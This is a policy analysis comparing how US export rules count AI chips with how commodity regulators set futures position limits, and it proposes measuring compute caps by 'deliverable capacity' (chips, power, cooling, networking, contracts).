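In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to shipments of "the product", which suggests a count of chips, but in the operative text it compares aggregate TPP. For a single model, the two measures give the same result. If US customers have received 1.6 million H200s, half is 800,000 chips, and half of their combined TPP is the TPP of 800,000 H200s. The choice would matter only if BIS pooled models with different TPP ratings. The operative text suggests it would not, because it compares exports with US shipments of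 "the same advanced computing commodities" and identifies those commodities by their specifications.

The period has a much larger effect. The US side of the comparison is a running total of shipments, from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. If US customers receive another 100,000 H200s after one application, the ceiling for the next application rises by 50,000. The ceiling never falls, even if American owners later scrap their chips.

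Counting over a shorter period would have produced a much lower limit. The Institute for Progress reports that recorded sales of H100s and H200s together peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 23,000 in the fourth. If BIS had counted only the last two quarters of 2025, half of the US total would be about 56,000, even if every chip was an H200 and three-quarters went to US customers. The running total allows more than ten times as many, mostly because it includes purchases American companies made before they moved to Blackwell chips.

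BIS gave no start date for counting exports. The word "aggregate" suggests that an applicant should add earlier exports to the ones it is requesting. If BIS tested each application separately, an exporter could export 800,000 chips under one licence and 800,000 more under the next, and the 50 per cent condition would limit only the size of a single application. It is also unclear whether an applicant must count other companies' exports. A final rule should settle both points in its text.

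A chip designed only for the Chinese market has no US shipments, so its export ceiling under the formula, half of US shipments, is zero. Exports of a weak chip with no American customers could therefore fail the condition while exports of a much stronger chip passed. This discourages manufacturers from designing chips specifically for China, but it also means that the ceiling depends more on how much Americans buy than on the chip's military or economic value.

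### One million or two million

Nvidia doesn't publish how many H200s it has sold to US customers, so outsiders have to estimate the ceiling. The Institute for Progress starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025.

1. It assumes that half were H200s, which gives 2.15 million.
2. It assumes that about 75 per cent of those went into use in the United States, which gives 1.61 million.
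3. The 50 per cent condition then allows about 806,000.

IFP's own result is 787,500, which would follow from sales of 4.2 million. The difference is too small to affect its conclusions. IFP then adds about 29,600 of AMD's MI325X chips, for a total of roughly 817,000, and treats one million as the probable upper limit in case sales or the US share were higher than assumed. The guess about the H200's share of sales has a large effect. If that share were 62 per cent and the other assumptions held, the ceiling for H200s alone would be one million.

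Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, about twice what the rule would allow. IFP uses this figure as a sign of demand. Halving the total of 4.3 million chips also gives about two million, but that would count H100s as H200s and foreign sales as American ones.

A count of H200 orders would have shown more than two million chips at a time when Nvidia had made fewer than half that many available. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March 2026, when it stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was restarting production after obtaining approvals from China. Neither the number ordered nor the number available shows how many chips China received.

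US officials also reportedly discussed limiting each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, but the January rule as published contains no limit per customer. Such a limit would have a different purpose from the 50 per cent condition. It would restrict how many chips one laboratory could gather for a training run, whereas a national ceiling alone would let a single buyer take everything. Thirteen customers could each buy 75,000 H200s and together stay just under a national ceiling of one million. But 75,000 H200s is still a large holding, with an aggregate TPP of about 1.2 billion, one and a half times what the Diffusion Rule allocated to a whole country.

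### What sales records miss

Sales records can overstate or understate a holder's computing power, even if every buyer is honest and nobody stockpiles, splits orders or smuggles.

A cap based on purchases or shipments counts idle chips in full. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 raises China's ceiling by half a chip whether it is in constant use or waiting for electricity in an American warehouse. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS made a partial exception for chips sent to a private company for development, manufacturing or storage. These chips did not use up the country's allocation, provided that the company did not train AI models on them. The exporter had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each site and update them at least every six months. This exception avoids counting chips that are passing through a factory, but it requires a second set of records in addition to sales records.

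Delays also make the count overstate what a country can run today. A licence could use part of a Diffusion Rule allocation up to a year before the chips left the seller, and installation adds a further delay. The error is largest when orders are growing fastest. If a country had 10,000 chips running and had just ordered 40,000, the count would be five times its current capacity. The count is still useful to a regulator who wants early warning, because it shows where computing power is likely to be next year.

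A cap based on purchases needs a way to subtract failed and retired chips, because a sales record doesn't change when a chip breaks. Suppose a country buys 49,900 H100s in 2025 and 5 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year. After two years it has about 45,000 working chips, but its purchase total is still 49,900. The Diffusion Rule would in principle have let it replace the missing 4,900. BIS would have needed reports of failures to do that fairly, and owners have a reason to exaggerate them. The January 2026 rule doesn't deduct failures on the American side, so chips that US companies have scrapped still increase the number that can be exported to China.

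Rented capacity produces the opposite error. CSIS reports that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If half of that powered AI chips needing 2 kW each, it would run about 157,000 of them. A purchase count assigns these chips to their owners and a country count assigns them to Malaysia, so neither adds to ByteDance's total or China's. The November 2026 rule addresses this gap with a threshold on remote access, which is a measure of use.

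A count of exports also omits domestic production. The Institute for Progress estimates that one million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture for itself in 2026, which implies domestic output worth about 250,000 H200s. If the United States allowed one million exports, China would gain the equivalent of about 1.25 million H200s. Halving exports would reduce that gain to about 750,000, a fall of 40 per cent. As Chinese output grows, the same cut in exports will reduce the total by a smaller proportion, even if the export count is accurate.

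The last omission is the factory capacity that a chip uses. An H200 made for China may take materials that could have gone into a better chip for an American buyer. IFP estimates that producing 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. Both chips use the same kind of eight-layer memory stack. Each H200 needs six stacks and each B200 needs eight, so 100,000 H200s use 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would have a combined TPP of 2.7 billion, compared with 1.58 billion for the H200s. The United States would therefore temporarily lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

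IFP's calculation assumes that the supply of memory is fixed, and IFP presents the result as the maximum effect. There is decent evidence for a nearly fixed supply in 2026. All three large memory suppliers said they had sold their production for the year, and Samsung, the only one planning a large expansion in 2026, was concentrating on a newer generation of memory. However, if suppliers could produce half of the extra stacks without cutting other orders, the number of B200s delayed would fall to 37,500. A shortage of logic chips or packaging could also change the ratio, because the H200 and B200 use different amounts of each.

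Selling chips to China can delay US orders if the chips are newly made, but not if they come from existing stock. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing H200s to China would deprive American customers, since few of them were buying H200s. It judged that the 250,000 H200s made in early 2026 had probably taken capacity from US orders. By IFP's ratio of B200s to H200s, that would mean up to 187,500 B200s delayed. A shipment count gives H200s from existing stock and newly made ones the same weight.

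BIS tried to cover this with a separate condition, which requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. BIS set no method for testing the claim, and Nvidia can't see TSMC's other orders or know what TSMC would do with spare capacity. IFP therefore recommends that BIS question TSMC and the memory suppliers directly. The condition could easily matter more than the 50 per cent ceiling. Nvidia's reported stock of about 950,000 H200s was close to the estimated ceiling, so almost any large new production run for China would have to meet the condition on factory capacity.

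## Position limits and deliverable supply in commodity markets

The American caps on AI chips compare a buyer's purchases with a fixed allowance or with what other customers have bought. In the weeks before a futures contract expires, commodity regulators instead compare each trader's position with the quantity of the commodity that sellers could actually deliver.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set quantity of something in a particular month, at a price the two sides agree today. Traders call the buyer long and the seller short. Exchanges standardise the terms (a US wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels), so anyone can get out early by making the opposite trade. A farmer who sold a December contract in June can buy one back in November and pay or collect the difference in price. Most traders do this, so only a small fraction of contracts end in delivery.

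Those few deliveries keep the futures price close to the price of real wheat. If it rose well above that price, people would buy wheat, sell futures and deliver until the gap closed. But this works only if sellers can find enough wheat to deliver. In a squeeze they can't, and traders who are long can charge them heavily to cancel their contracts. A corner is a squeeze that someone sets up on purpose by building a long position larger than others can deliver against, often while buying up the commodity as well.

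### An invented squeeze

Suppose sellers can deliver only 5 million bushels of wheat this month, enough to fill 1,000 contracts, and one buyer holds all 1,500 outstanding contracts. The buyer paid $6 a bushel, the current price of wheat. Sellers of 1,000 contracts deliver. Sellers of the other 500 have no wheat, so they must buy back their contracts, and only this buyer can sell to them. If the buyer demands $9 a bushel, they pay an extra $3 a bushel on 2.5 million bushels, or $7.5 million.

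The buyer now owns 5 million bushels that it never wanted. Selling them all at once pushes the price down, say to $5, and costs the buyer $5 million. Traders call this step "burying the corpse". The buyer still makes $2.5 million from the squeeze.

The squeeze would fail if the stranded sellers could bring in more wheat from further away in time. If that cost an extra $1 a bushel, they would never pay the buyer more than $7. The buyer would collect $2.5 million from them and lose $5 million on the wheat. A squeeze therefore depends on how much wheat can reach the delivery points before the deadline at a reasonable cost, and very little on the size of the national harvest.

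A position limit caps the position one trader may hold. If the limit is 25 per cent of deliverable supply, this buyer can hold at most 250 contracts. Sellers can deliver against all 250 and still have enough supply for another 750, so the buyer cannot squeeze them. Four traders at the limit would hold 1,000 contracts, exactly the deliverable supply, so a squeeze of the same kind would need at least five traders acting together.

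The limit doesn't restrict the total number of contracts. Ten unrelated buyers could hold 250 each and leave sellers 1,500 contracts short of deliverable wheat, although the buyers would compete to release sellers from their contracts. The limit also doesn't restrict ownership of the wheat itself. A trader who held 250 contracts and owned 800 contracts' worth of the deliverable wheat would leave sellers only 200 contracts' worth to find elsewhere, and could squeeze them on the remaining 50.

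### The 25 per cent rule

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, set its current position limits in *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021). Nine farm contracts, including corn, wheat, soybeans and cotton, had been subject to federal limits for decades. The rule extended limits to 16 more commodities, with compliance required from January 2022, and later to equivalent swaps, private contracts with much the same financial effect.

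The CFTC set each spot-month limit, which applies just before and during delivery, at or below 25 per cent of estimated deliverable supply. The corn limit is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels, which implies an estimated supply of at least 24 million bushels. The crude oil limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last three days of trading, as sellers have less time to find more oil. Exchanges may set lower limits.

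The CFTC took the 25 per cent figure from long practice, not from a model of squeezes. In the invented market, a limit of 900 contracts would also have stopped a lone buyer who owned no wheat. The lower 25 per cent limit leaves room for errors in the estimate of deliverable supply and for traders who already own some of the commodity.

CFTC guidance defines deliverable supply as the quantity of a commodity that meets the contract's specifications and that sellers can reasonably expect to obtain at market value through normal channels, at the delivery points during the delivery period. The 5 million bushels in the example might be an estimate of this quantity.

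| Wheat | Million bushels |
|---|---|
| In approved warehouses | 6.0 |
| Too poor in quality for the contract | −1.0 |
| Promised to millers under long-term agreements | −1.5 |
| Able to arrive in time at normal cost | +1.5 |
| Deliverable supply | 5.0 |

The deduction for long-term agreements is the hardest to get right. The wheat is in the right place, but its owner can't deliver it to a futures trader without breaking an existing agreement. Under the guidance, the exchange must leave out such supplies unless it can show that holders regularly make them available on the open market. There is little public information about private agreements, so the exchange may have to ask the companies concerned. If it mistakenly counted the millers' wheat in this example, estimated deliverable supply would rise to 1,300 contracts and the limit to 325.

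Exchanges submit estimates of deliverable supply, with their data and a description of their method, and CFTC staff review them. Exchanges know their markets well, but they earn fees on every trade, which gives them some reason to prefer high limits. Under the guidance, estimates should include monthly figures for at least three years where the data allow, which keeps one unusual harvest from determining the limit.

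The rule has no fixed timetable for revision. An exchange must provide a new estimate when the CFTC asks for one, and may offer one at any time. In practice, limits can remain unchanged for decades, as the spot-month limit for corn did at 600 contracts before this rule doubled it. The CFTC described the old framework as "largely a historical remnant".

### Limits in earlier months

Outside the spot month, the CFTC bases its limits on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. A trader may hold 10 per cent of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 per cent of the rest. With open interest of 400,000, the limit is:

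10% × 50,000 + 2.5% × 350,000 = 5,000 + 8,750 = 13,750 contracts

In a hypothetical wheat market with deliverable supply equal to 1,000 contracts, a trader may hold up to 13,750 contracts for later months but no more than 250 in the expiring contract once the spot month begins. The actual limits for corn have a similar ratio, at 57,800 contracts in other months and 1,200 in the spot month.

The quantity used to set the limit changes as delivery approaches because the risk changes. Six months before delivery, nobody knows how much wheat will be in the warehouses, and a high price would draw more in. Traders will also close out most of the 400,000 contracts through opposite trades. The worry at that stage is that one trader is so large that its trading alone moves the price, and its share of the market is a fair guide to that risk. Close to delivery, the stock of wheat is almost fixed, and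 a trader with a small share of all contracts can still hold contracts for more wheat than sellers can deliver.

A weakness of basing position limits on open interest is that open interest grows with trading. If speculators doubled it to 800,000 contracts, the limit would rise to 23,750 even if the country had no more wheat than before.

Federal limits outside the spot month apply only to the nine farm contracts. For the other 16 commodities, exchanges can choose between limits and position accountability. Accountability is closer to a trigger threshold than to a cap. A trader who reaches a certain level must explain its position if the exchange asks, and the exchange can order it to stop buying or reduce its position.

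### Whose position, and for what purpose

To stop traders from avoiding a limit by splitting their positions across accounts, the CFTC adds together all the positions a person controls. It also adds those of any firm in which the person owns 10 per cent or more, unless an exemption applies, and treats people who agree to trade together as one person. Suppose the limit is 250 contracts, and a fund holds 150 and owns 12 per cent of a trading company that holds 120. Both positions count in full, so the fund has 270 contracts and is over the limit. It may be able to keep the positions separate if it can show that the company makes its trading decisions independently.

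Hedgers can get exemptions. A grain merchant with 5 million bushels in store might sell 1,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in price. That is four times the example's limit of 250, but the merchant is no threat to the market, since it owns the wheat it has promised to deliver. Without an exemption, three-quarters of its stock would be unprotected. The CFTC also exempts certain spread positions, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related one. It ended some older "risk management" exemptions, which had let financial firms exceed the limits on farm commodities to offset the risk from products they sold to investors.

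Hedgers on the buying side are harder to judge. A flour mill that will need wheat in December has a good commercial reason to buy December contracts, but on the exchange's books its position looks the same as that of a trader preparing to corner the market.

Many futures contracts settle in cash instead of by delivery. At expiry, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a reference price. Sellers don't have to obtain the commodity, so they can't run short of it as they can with physical delivery, but a trader with a large position can profit by moving the reference price. If that reference is the final price of a physically delivered contract, the trader can squeeze the physical market and profit on both contracts.

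For this reason, federal spot-month limits also cover cash-settled contracts linked to the 25 physical ones, and traders must count the two kinds separately. If they could offset one against the other, a trader could buy 1,500 physical contracts, sell 1,250 cash-settled ones and report a net position of 250, while still holding every contract it needed for the squeeze. The ordinary limit for natural gas is 2,000 contracts, but a trader who holds no physical contracts may hold 10,000 cash-settled ones on each exchange.

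### Ferruzzi and the evidence on limits

In July 1989, the Italian agricultural group Ferruzzi held contracts on the Chicago Board of Trade for more than 20 million bushels of soybeans. The limit for speculators was 3 million, but Ferruzzi had a hedging exemption because its businesses processed and exported soybeans. It also owned much of the deliverable stock. The CFTC withdrew the exemption, and on 11 July the exchange ordered anyone holding more than 3 million bushels in the July contract to cut the position by at least 20 per cent a day. Ferruzzi denied that it was manipulating the market. Soybean prices fell after the order, and farmers sued the exchange over their losses.

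A limit of 3 million bushels would probably have prevented the crisis if it had applied to Ferruzzi. But Ferruzzi, the only trader large enough to be dangerous, was exempt and had a plausible commercial reason to hold a large position. The exchange had to use emergency powers in the last days of the contract. The episode is therefore decent evidence for the limit, and fairly strong evidence against the exemption.

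Limits on one exchange can also push positions to another. In August 2006, the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its natural gas positions. Amaranth reduced its positions there but moved much of its trading to the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), where the same controls did not then apply, so the order did little to reduce its total exposure. The fund collapsed the following month after losing billions of dollars.

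A limit based on the supply of a commodity may also miss a shortage of something else, such as storage. On 20 April 2020, as demand collapsed in the pandemic, the expiring US crude oil contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel. There was plenty of oil to deliver, but storage at the delivery point in Oklahoma was nearly full or already booked, so buyers with nowhere to put the oil paid others to take over their contracts.

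Since 1936, US law has also authorised limits for a purpose broader than delivery, which is to prevent "excessive speculation" from causing sudden or unreasonable price changes. The evidence for limits on this ground is weaker. The economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders, for example, found little sign in 2010 that buying by index funds had caused the commodity boom of 2007 and 2008. A federal court also struck down most of the CFTC's 2011 rule, and the CFTC abandoned three later proposals before it finished the current one. In the current rule, the CFTC accepted that it must find limits on physical commodities necessary before imposing them.

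### Computing as a commodity

On 11 August 2026, the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced futures on the cost of renting two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. They would trade on NYMEX, which CME Group owns, and follow rental indexes from the data company Silicon Data. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. CME Group planned to start trading on 5 October, subject to CFTC review, with monthly contracts reaching three years ahead (*Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026).

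The contracts would settle in cash. Suppose an AI company expects to rent 1,000 H100s next June and buys 1,000 June contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the contracts settle at $3.00, it receives $0.50 × 730 hours × 1,000 contracts, or $365,000. That covers the extra rent if its supplier's price has also risen by $0.50 an hour. The company still has to find 1,000 chips to rent, because the contracts give it no right to any hardware.

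Trading did not begin in October. On 21 September, the CFTC told CME Group that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The same site's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) describes a letter of 4 November in which CME Group agreed to the CFTC's request for another 60 days, on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. The second extension takes the review into January 2027.

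CME Group had reason to worry about rivals. ICE had announced its own compute futures in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE's Owner Plans Its Own Futures Market for Computing Power* (2026). The prediction market Kalshi may have moved sooner. In *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, Bautzer (2026) reported a complaint from CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, that Kalshi already offered a similar product while CME's faced a long review. But in November, 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, relaying the Financial Times, listed Kalshi among the firms that had announced plans.

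The NYMEX contracts aren't trading yet, so no position limit applies to them, and CME Group's notice lists sizes, fees and trading hours but no limit. Chip rental isn't among the 25 commodities with federal limits, so NYMEX would have to adopt its own limits or accountability levels, as far as these are "necessary and appropriate". It is unclear what NYMEX would base them on.

In August, the CFTC published a request for comment on compute derivatives, which the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher summarised in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026). The CFTC proposed no new rules but asked, among other things, how to estimate the deliverable supply of compute, what the estimate would be, and whether exchanges need limits at all. Comments closed on 20 October.

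### What would a limit on compute futures measure?

An estimate modelled on wheat would start with all the H100s in service and subtract those already in use or reserved. Suppose there are one million, of which owners use 700,000 themselves and customers have reserved 260,000 under long agreements. That leaves 40,000 that a new customer could rent this month. Since one contract covers one chip for a month, deliverable supply is 40,000 contracts and a 25 per cent limit is 10,000. Without the two deductions, the limit would be 250,000, more than six times the number of chips available to rent.

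The deductions would be hard to check. Larsen and colleagues report the CFTC's preliminary view that most of the money in this market moves through private agreements, whose terms the parties don't disclose. Chips are also less uniform than standard wheat, since the rental price of the same model varies with its location, the cluster around it and the level of service. The CFTC expects an exchange would have to standardise these details before a contract could work.

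Computing time can't be stored, so the hours when a chip sits idle are lost. An estimate of deliverable wheat can include grain from last year's harvest, but one for compute can include only the chips that will be running in the delivery month. This is one reason to look at deliverable capacity when capping chip holdings. Electricity is a closer precedent than wheat or oil, and exchanges already list cash-settled electricity futures. In a squeeze on a physically delivered compute contract, sellers would have no reserve to draw on, and the trader squeezing them would have to use or re-rent the chips at once or lose the hours.

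The NYMEX contracts would settle in cash, so the more pressing danger is that someone manipulates the index. The CFTC noted that some published price series rely partly on rates that computing providers post themselves. A computing provider might change its posted rate, move chips on or off a marketplace that feeds the index, or hold back trades while the index provider collects prices. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes built from short-term rentals would very probably attract manipulation because the samples are small and cheap to move, 金融界 reported. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create the appearance of demand.

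Suppose an index averages the posted rates of 2,000 chips, and one provider owns 500 of them. The provider raises its rate by $0.40 an hour, which lifts the index by $0.10. In the worst case, all 500 chips go unrented for the month, and the provider loses $912,500 in rent at $2.50 an hour. Each futures contract it holds gains $73, so it needs more than 12,500 contracts to make a profit, and a limit of 10,000 would make the scheme unprofitable. But if the index covers only 400 chips, the provider can produce the same rise with 100 of them. Its loss then falls to $182,500 and its break-even point to 2,500 contracts, so it could profit while staying within the limit of 10,000.

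Deliverable supply was 40,000 contracts in both versions, so a limit of 25 per cent of it is right in one version and wrong in the other. For a contract that settles against an index, the limit should be based on the cost of moving the index, which depends on how many real transactions the index uses and how many companies they come from. NYMEX could lower the limit when the sample is small, or Silicon Data could leave out posted rates at which nobody rents.

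The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group's announcement, and has decided to trade the contracts that settle against Silicon Data's indexes, according to 金融界. There is no sign of misconduct, and established markets also have benchmarks whose owners have trading interests. But a position limit would only restrict how many contracts DRW could hold, and the CFTC would need separate rules to keep traders out of the price calculation.

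Supporters of the contracts say waiting also has drawbacks. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the CFTC that without an American market, trading may move to scattered platforms or offshore. Cloud companies want to lock in their future prices, and lenders that accept chips as collateral want a public price for valuing them. The CFTC plans further meetings with the companies that compile the indexes.

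## Deliverable capacity as the measure for compute

Commodity regulators estimate how much wheat or oil sellers can bring to the delivery point before a contract expires. The equivalent for computing is a holder's deliverable capacity, the number of chips it could have running by a given date. That number depends on whichever input is scarcest.

### One fleet at two dates

For a single site, deliverable capacity by day T is the smallest of five numbers:

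D(T) = min(chips, power, cooling, networking, contracts)

All five are numbers of chips. "Chips" is how many the holder will have by day T. The others are how many the site's electricity can run, how many its cooling can serve, how many its network can connect, and how many the holder's contracts leave it free to use. The formula takes the smallest number instead of adding up the shortfalls because a chip that has no power doesn't need cooling either.

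In this example, Firm A again starts with 100,000 chips and 100 MW of power. Over the next year, it receives 20,000 more chips, enlarges its cooling and network, and gets another 80 MW from the grid. It also leases 10,000 chips to a partner, which will run them in its own building.

| How many chips A could run, judging by | Within 30 days | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on hand | 100,000 | 120,000 |
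| Power, at 1.5 kW a chip | 66,700 | 120,000 |
| Cooling | 75,000 | 105,000 |
| Networking | 70,000 | 115,000 |
| Contracts | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| **Deliverable capacity** | **66,700** | **105,000** |

Power is the bottleneck at 30 days and cooling at 12 months. Under a cap of 80,000 chips, A complies if the rule counts capacity deliverable within 30 days but is well over the limit if it counts capacity deliverable within a year. The rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the period.

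The 12-month figure is the number of chips A could be running at the end of the year, which is higher than its average for the year. If the new power arrives after ten months, A runs 66,700 chips for ten months and 105,000 for two, an average of about 73,000. A cap on total computation in a year should use the average, while a cap on the largest training run a holder could start should use the 12-month figure, because a run can begin in December and continue into the next year.

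For a holder with several sites, the regulator should calculate each site's capacity separately and add the results when measuring over a short period, but it can pool the sites' chips and power over a long one. Suppose a firm has 50,000 chips and power for 80,000 in Ohio, and 50,000 chips and power for 20,000 in Texas. It has enough total power for all 100,000 chips, but this month it can run only 70,000 because the spare power is in Ohio. Given a few months, it could truck 30,000 chips from Texas to Ohio and run all 100,000.

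The networking number is the hardest to determine. According to Microsoft's *The yield imperative*, the productivity of a large cluster depends on congestion, failure recovery and the placement of work as well as on fast links. Inspectors can count cables and switches, but they would struggle to judge how well a firm's engineers use them. A rule that counts connected chips is cruder but much easier to apply.

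### A count for each holder or a share of the total

A regulator can use deliverable capacity to set a cap in two ways. It can limit each holder to a fixed number of chips, such as 80,000, that it could run within 12 months. Or it can estimate how many chips all holders together could run and limit each one to a share of that total.

The CFTC takes the share approach, with a limit of 25 per cent of deliverable supply. It estimates what sellers can deliver to set the total, but counts a trader's own position in full. Suppose all firms together could run 900,000 chips within 30 days, and a regulator limits each firm to 10 per cent of that, or 90,000. A is over the limit if the regulator follows the CFTC and counts all 100,000 chips A holds, but under it if the regulator counts only the 66,700 A can run.

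For a cap against hoarding, the CFTC's version is better, because nobody else can use the chips that A leaves idle. For a safety cap, a share is the wrong kind of limit, because each holder's ceiling rises when the others build. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. A 10 per cent ceiling would have tripled too, although large training runs became no safer. The ceiling would also have penalised firms for growing faster than the rest. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, and a firm growing at that rate would have gone from 9 to 12 per cent of the total in twelve months.

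### The argument from position limits

The case for counting each holder's deliverable capacity is drawn from position-limit practice. It runs as follows:

1. A cap exists to limit what a holder can do with computing.
2. What a holder can do depends on how much it can run in time.
3. Purchases differ from that amount by enough to matter.
4. Regulators can estimate deliverable capacity well enough to enforce a limit on it.
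5. So a cap should count deliverable capacity and not purchases.

The argument for measuring deliverable capacity applies when a cap is meant to limit training runs or a rival country's total computing. It doesn't apply when the aim is to prevent hoarding, because idle chips still take supply from everyone else.

A holder's abilities depend on what it can run in time, and the relevant period depends on the danger the cap is meant to address. Chips that will have no power for a year don't matter if the danger is a training run that could start tomorrow, but they matter almost as much as running chips if the danger is anything the holder might train over the next three years.

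The scarce input can also change quickly. According to a timeline of executives' remarks compiled by the investor Tunguz, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2025 that his company was out of GPUs. In October, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said his company had chips but no "warm shells", meaning finished buildings ready for hardware. In February 2026, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai named power, land and supply chains as constraints. A cap that counted only chips could have lost little accuracy in early 2025, but by autumn it would have overstated what Microsoft could run. A rule that takes the smallest of several numbers adjusts to such changes without an amendment.

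In some places chips are scarcer than power. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At 2 kW a chip, the campus could power 2.5 million chips. If the whole campus were ready at once and received every imported chip, it would have spare power for five years, and during that time a count of chips purchased would measure its capacity quite well.

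### Chips waiting for power

Purchases exceed working capacity even without an electricity shortage, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay of several months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and OpenAI's use of it. If the total stock triples every year, a three-month delay means that 24 per cent of the computing power sold so far isn't running yet. If the stock grew by 30 per cent a year, the same delay would leave about 6 per cent not yet running. Purchases are therefore a tolerable guide to capacity in a mature market, but a bad one when the stock is growing rapidly.

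Power shortages widen the gap, and the best-documented case is the Amazon racks reported in October 2026. AWS had usually taken ownership of racks once they reached the data centre, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* (2026). Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it can take ownership before the site is ready. A count of the chips AWS owned would have risen partly because AWS changed when it takes ownership. Infobae reports that at least one AWS team had no clear plan for moving its incoming racks into data centres.

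Assuming a rack of 72 chips costs $4 million, the $5 billion of racks that AWS expected in August 2026 would contain 90,000 chips and need up to 178 MW. But as Báo Mới points out, the $5 billion was a forecast of deliveries. There is no public figure for how many servers are in storage, what they are worth or how long they will stay there.

Estimates for the whole industry are much rougher. Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI boom, put the value of chips in storage or without power at $200 billion to $300 billion in September 2026, according to Infobae. At the same assumed price, $250 billion would buy 4.5 million chips, over a fifth of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide data. In a market that triples every year, a three-month installation delay would leave a similar share of chips idle. The number of chips has grown more slowly than their combined performance, so ordinary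 delay probably can't explain all of the idle chips. Still, Zitron's figure could be roughly right without much of the hardware being stranded.

Infobae also reports Morgan Stanley's warning that US data centres will be 32 GW short of power through 2028. That figure is a different measure because it compares the power that planned data centres will need with the power they are likely to get, and many of the chips for them don't exist yet.

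The construction figures are firmer. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so most of the US capacity due in 2026 but not yet under construction can't open on time. The research firm Sightline Climate expects 30 to 50 per cent of the AI data centres planned for 2026 to be delayed or cancelled. Companies have scheduled more than 25 GW for 2027 but have less than 10 GW under construction.

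Labour is part of the problem. Infobae reported that an AWS infrastructure executive told his team that west Texas had too few plumbers and electricians, and that Amazon would have to build housing for workers who would stay two or three years.

There is good evidence that chip purchases overstate how much compute holders can run, and that the gap is large enough for a firm's purchases to exceed a limit when its usable compute does not. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the gap is for a particular firm, which is a problem for writing deliverable capacity into law.

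### How good the estimate would be

Most public figures for companies' chip holdings are purchase counts, including the ownership estimates that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI says its totals cover chips that have been delivered but are "not necessarily already online". An outsider who wants to know what is running has to look at buildings and power instead.

Estimating a firm's capacity from public records can work surprisingly well. *Amazon is building 44 GW of data centers* (2026), by the research firm Cleanview, draws on hundreds of utility filings, air permits and county records to list the location and power capacity of 825 Amazon data centres on 149 US campuses. Converting power capacity into a number of chips adds some error. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by roughly 2 in one place, and by 2.5 in another, to get the power of the whole facility. With chips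 rated at 1 kW, a 100 MW site holds 50,000 on the lower factor and 40,000 on the higher. A regulator that can demand records from a domestic firm doesn't have to rely on these estimates.

The 12-month figure is harder to determine because it is a forecast. If Firm A's new grid connection is late, its capacity at the end of the year will still be 66,700 instead of 105,000. A regulator who gave the connection a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time would expect about 89,700. Under a cap of 80,000, A would then be in breach because of electricity that might not arrive in time. The regulator could limit this error by counting a connection only once construction has begun.

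Estimates of a rival country's deliverable capacity are less reliable. In a CSIS paper, Harithas warned that China could put AI clusters at aluminium smelters or near large dams, where heavy power use looks normal, and that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. So the claim that regulators can estimate deliverable capacity is reasonable for a domestic firm over a few months but weak for China over any period. American sellers do at least keep records of the chips they export.

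### Stockpiles

A cap on running chips doesn't stop anyone from buying chips they can't power today but may be able to power next year. Suppose Firm C owns 300,000 H100s, has power for 70,000 and faces a cap of 80,000 running chips. It complies for two years, until a new 345 MW power connection opens and it switches on the other 230,000 chips within weeks.

With its original 70,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, C would have needed about 413 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, the level above which two of the draft international agreements would prohibit training. With all 300,000 chips it needs about 96 days, so the regulator has about three months to notice the breach, order C to stop and win any appeal. The regulator may also have to take away chips that C bought lawfully.

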